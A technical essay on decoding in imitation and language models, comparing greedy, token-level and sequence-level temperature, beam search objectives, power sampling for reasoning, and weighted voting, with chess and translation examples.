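An imitator that always takes the most probable action can also go back and forth forever. Suppose that in one corner of a maze it assigns probability 0.6 to moving right and 0.4 to moving up, and that in the square to the right it assigns 0.6 to moving left and 0.4 to moving down. If it sees only its current square, it will keep moving between the two. If it samples its actions instead, it has a 0.4 probability of leaving the loop at each step, so it escapes after 2.5 steps on average. Greedy decoding can trap a language model in a loop too, but there the repeated text makes another repetition more probable.

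Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration*, warn about this kind of left-right loop. They compared a method that samples its actions with an earlier one that takes the most probable action. On their scale, a random player scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the sampling method scored 1.00 and the earlier one scored −0.42, which is worse than random. This comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the sampling method also had a different network design and selected its training examples differently.

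Chess has some protection against such loops, because captures and pawn moves cannot be undone and the opponent changes the position. But a network that sees only the current board can still repeat moves until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule for this. If a move would bring about the same position for the third time, which allows a draw, their program counts that move as a draw when choosing what to play.

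An imitator can get stuck for reasons other than taking the most probable action. An early version of Pearce and Zhu's network received several recent frames at once and often got stuck in doors and corners. Giving the network a form of memory instead largely solved this, even though the final version still used the most probable movement.

An imitator that sees the recent past can learn to repeat its own last action. Someone who is walking forward is usually still walking forward a fraction of a second later, so the last action predicts the next one very well in the training data. A network that relies on this pattern keeps doing what it just did, even when it has walked into a wall. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) found this problem in simulated control tasks and proposed a training method that makes it harder for the network to rely on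 its previous action. In all six tasks, the method made the actions less repetitive and raised the reward. On a simulated walking robot, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296.

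## Does it matter whether each step or the whole sequence is maximised?

The chess networks and the exact translation search both favour probable outputs, but the networks do so one move at a time, while the search does so over whole translations. At a temperature near 0, a ChessFormer plays its most probable move, and then an opponent it does not control replies. Exact search can choose a translation with an improbable first token, such as the end token, if the whole translation is more probable than any other.

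This difference explains much of the problem of empty translations. With Stahlberg and Byrne's network, exact search often returned an empty translation, and greedy decoding never did. But the difference cannot explain the whole contrast between chess and text, because greedy decoding also works one step at a time, and it usually made GPT-2 repeat itself.

### Two kinds of low temperature

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose outputs begin with either A or B. Two outputs begin with A and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. Two begin with B and have 0.25 each. As first tokens, A and B are equally probable, and ordinary temperature leaves equal probabilities equal. Sequence-level temperature raises the probability of each complete output to the power 1/τ instead. At τ = 0.5, the total for A becomes

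(0.1² + 0.4²) / (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.576

No choice of ordinary temperatures can reproduce this, even with a different one at each step.

| Output | Unchanged | Token-level, τ = 0.5 | Sequence-level, τ = 0.5 | Token-level, τ near 0 | Sequence-level, τ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, less probable | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| A, more probable | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1 |
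| B, each of two | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 |

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact factor that token-level temperature leaves out. With α = 1/τ, token-level temperature gives each possible next token a weight of p^α, where p is its probability. Sequence-level temperature gives it p^α × ζ, where ζ is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the example, ζ is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 after A and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after B, which gives A its advantage.

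The factor ζ has its maximum value, 1, when only one continuation is possible or the output has ended. It shrinks as probability spreads over more continuations, so sequence-level temperature favours the end token. Suppose a translation model gives the empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise writes six words, choosing each from ten equally probable ones. It can then produce a million equally probable six-word translations.

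| α | τ | Chance of an empty output, token-level | Chance of an empty output, sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 in 10 trillion | 99% |

Lowering the temperature token by token makes the empty output vanish, while lowering it over whole sequences makes the empty output nearly certain.

### How human raters judged sequence-level sampling

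Sampling at a sequence-level temperature looks impossible at first, because rescaling the probabilities requires a sum over every possible output. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues avoided the sum with selective sampling, which works by rejection:

1. Draw a complete output from the model at a temperature of 1.
2. Discard it if its probability is above a cutoff c, which they set at the point where human ratings had begun to fall.
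3. Otherwise keep it with probability (p/c)^(1/τ − 1), where p is its probability. At τ = 0.5, an output half as probable as the cutoff has an even chance of surviving.
4. Repeat until enough outputs survive.

The remaining outputs follow the sequence-level distribution exactly, except that the most probable outputs, which together had less than 0.5% of the probability, are missing. All outputs had 30 tokens, so the method could not gain by stopping early.

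Raters nevertheless scored selective sampling below top-p, top-k and ordinary temperature sampling when the methods produced equally diverse text. One cause may be that selective sampling used the same cutoff for every prompt. To look for another cause, the researchers paired outputs from three common decoding settings with plain samples that had the same total probability. Raters clearly preferred the outputs from ordinary temperature sampling at 0.7, but their preference was less clear for the other two settings.

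Two texts can have the same total probability and differ in quality. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Nine tokens at 0.32 and one at about 3 in a million have the same total, but the second text probably contains a word that makes no sense. Token-level temperature suppresses that word when the decoder reaches it, whereas a sequence-level method uses only the total and so scores the two texts equally.

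### What beam search maximises

Beam search also works step by step, and it may owe its success to a similar preference. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that beam search maximises exactly. They start from a token's surprisal, u = −log p, which is another name for its information. For greedy decoding, the objective is

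log P(y | x) − λ × Σ (uₜ − the lowest surprisal available at step t)²

With λ = 0, this is ordinary exact search. As λ grows without limit, the penalty for departing from the most probable next token outweighs any gain in the probability of the whole sequence, so the best output is the one greedy decoding finds. A similar penalty on sets of k partial outputs yields beam search.

The penalty is large for empty translations. If the end token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first position, its surprisal is 9.2. If the most probable first word has a surprisal of 1, the squared difference is about 67. Even with a λ of 0.1, the empty translation loses 6.7 units of log-probability, which is equivalent to being about 800 times less probable. A sentence that stays close to the top choice at every step loses very little.

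Meister, Vieira and Cotterell connect this to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "the family that you cook for", the optional word "that" marks the start of a relative clause, so "you" does not have to both introduce the clause and begin its content. By contrast, an empty translation puts all its information into a single token.

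They tested the idea on German-English and English-French translation. As they strengthened the penalty, exact search's scores approached those of beam search at its best beam size. Translations with more even surprisal also had higher BLEU scores. On 1,000 test sentences, ordinary beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU with a beam of 5 to 14.7 with a beam of 500. With penalties for uneven or high surprisal, the scores stayed above 35.

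Dividing by length also kept the score above 35, so much of the benefit may come from ruling out short outputs. The penalties that measured evenness most directly, through the variance of surprisal or the difference between neighbouring tokens, did worst. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell suggest that the other penalties did better because they also penalise high surprisal. Evenness alone cannot make text good, since a loop in which every token has a probability of 0.99 is almost perfectly even.

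### Sampling whole solutions to mathematics problems

The evidence from reasoning tasks favours using whole sequences. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled solutions from the sequence-level distribution with α = 4, without further training or checking any answers. They argue that a reasoning model can go wrong by choosing a token whose probability comes from many improbable continuations. The factor ζ lowers the weight of such a token and favours one with a few highly probable continuations.

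Rejection sampling is too wasteful for long solutions, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing from a distribution without computing the sum over all outcomes:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the model at an ordinary temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it in the same way.
3. Compare the old and new versions. Accept the new one with a probability that depends on the ratio of their probabilities raised to the power α, corrected for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each version.
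4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add another block, until the solution ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

If the rewrites came from the model at a temperature of 1, the acceptance probability for α = 4 would simplify to the cube of the ratio. The sampler would always accept a more probable version, and would accept a version half as probable an eighth of the time. The results would follow the sequence-level distribution with unlimited repetitions, but ten only approximate it.

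Karan and Du compared single answers from this sampler with answers from versions of the same models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

| Model | Test | Plain sampling | Low token-level temperature | Sequence-level sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
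| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Sequence-level sampling beat low-temperature sampling in every row, but low temperature alone accounted for more than half of its gain over plain sampling in eight of the nine. Some of the remaining differences are small, such as the 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA, which amount to three questions out of 198. The largest win over GRPO, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO training had made the model worse at programming.

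Of the exponents Karan and Du tried on MATH500, α = 4 did best, though accuracy changed little above 2. They expected an intermediate value to do best, since the single most probable solution need not be the best one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions were also longer with this sampler, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600 for plain sampling.

In the invented translation example, α = 4 made 99% of the outputs empty. The sampler may avoid this problem here because its search is incomplete. To find an empty solution, it would have to rewrite from the first token and draw the end token there at a temperature of 0.25, which almost never happens in ten attempts per block. If so, failing to reach the exact distribution helps the sampler, much as search errors help beam search.

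Because of the rewriting, the method uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Later work mostly makes it faster. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ for a few promising next tokens by sampling continuations of each, and report cutting the waiting time by more than a factor of ten. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial solutions in parallel and reweights them as it goes. It reports accuracy equal to or better than the rewriting method's, at up to 17.6 times the speed.

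### One probable mistake against many correct solutions

Sequence-level sharpening can go wrong, as it does in the egg problem used earlier to explain self-consistency. The right answer, 18, has a total probability of 50%, and the wrong answer, 26, has 20%. But the 50% is spread over ten solutions, each less probable than either of the two that reach 26. Sharpening with α = 4 raises each solution's probability to the fourth power before the totals are added up, which puts 26 ahead by about 80% to 20%. A majority vote over many sharpened samples would return the wrong answer almost every time.

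Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found signs of this in practice. They drew eight solutions per problem from three models and compared an ordinary majority vote with one that weighted each solution by p³, which estimates the result of voting over samples sharpened with α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test. These are the results on LiveAoPSBench, a set of competition mathematics problems:

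| Model | One solution | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% |

In one setting, sharpening raised the typical probability of a correct solution from 43.3% to 46.4%. But the strongest competing wrong answer gained more, so the right answer went from 13.2 points ahead of it to 7.2 points behind.

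The same exponent also affects some problems far more than others. If two solutions differ by 1 in log-probability, the weight p³ favours the more probable one by a factor of about 20. If they differ by 10, the factor is about 10¹³, so the more probable solution effectively decides the vote. Yang and colleagues therefore tried weights based on each solution's rank among the eight, with a limit on how much the top ones could gain. These weights beat the ordinary majority vote in five of the nine settings and never lost by more than about one point.

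These results do not contradict those of Karan and Du, who judged single answers. The weighted vote also beat a single plain sample in seven of the nine settings. Yang and colleagues only reweighted eight ordinary samples in this comparison, so a sampler that searches for more probable solutions might behave differently.

### When a more probable solution is a better one

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study sharpening as a way for a model to improve without outside feedback. Their theory concerns how many samples a model needs to find its own most probable response and learn to produce it. This number depends on the average of 1/P(mode), so a mode with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes thousands of samples to find. The theory assumes that the mode is worth finding, so they test that assumption separately.

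They sampled up to 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the one with the highest total probability. This beat plain sampling for every combination of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding on at least one task for every model, but not on every task. In every combination they examined, correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones.

Drawing more responses sometimes lowered accuracy. With weak models, probability was a poor guide to correctness. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic problems, the method selected short responses that left out the reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

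Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses also gives some protection against rare bad outputs. An empty response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in only about 0.5% of such samples, so the choice is usually among ordinary responses.

### The most probable game of chess

A ChessFormer writes even a single chess move as a sequence, one character at a time. Suppose that three knight moves have a probability of 0.2 each and the pawn move d4 has 0.4. Knight moves start with N, so greedy decoding writes N, which has a probability of 0.6, and then produces a knight move, although d4 is the most probable move. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable sequence if that sequence has a probability above one half. Every token in the sequence must then also have a probability above one half, so no alternative token can be more probable. When the players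 in the training data are more divided, a ChessFormer at a temperature near 0 may therefore miss their most common move.

Zhang and colleagues did not search for the most probable complete game, but it would probably be very short. Even if every move had a probability of 0.5, a game of 38 moves per side would have a probability of about 10⁻²³. The scholar's mate, a trap popular with beginners, takes seven moves counting both sides: 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nf6 4.Qxf7, checkmate. If those moves had an average probability of only 0.2, the game would be about 10¹⁸ times as probable as the long one. If the training records include games abandoned after a move or two, one of those might be more probable still.

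Such a transcript is useless as a plan for winning, because a search over whole transcripts chooses the moves of both sides, as if the opponent had agreed to cooperate. Black's third move is a blunder that allows the checkmate, and the search includes it because it helps to end the game quickly. A translation model, by contrast, writes every word of its output, so nothing prevents a search from ending the output early.

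Recalculating after each reply would not solve the problem, because the factor ζ would still favour moves after which the rest of the game is short or easy to predict. It would favour walking into checkmate as much as delivering it. Chess programs that look ahead score a line of play by who is winning at the end of it, on the basis that the opponent will choose the most damaging replies, however improbable.
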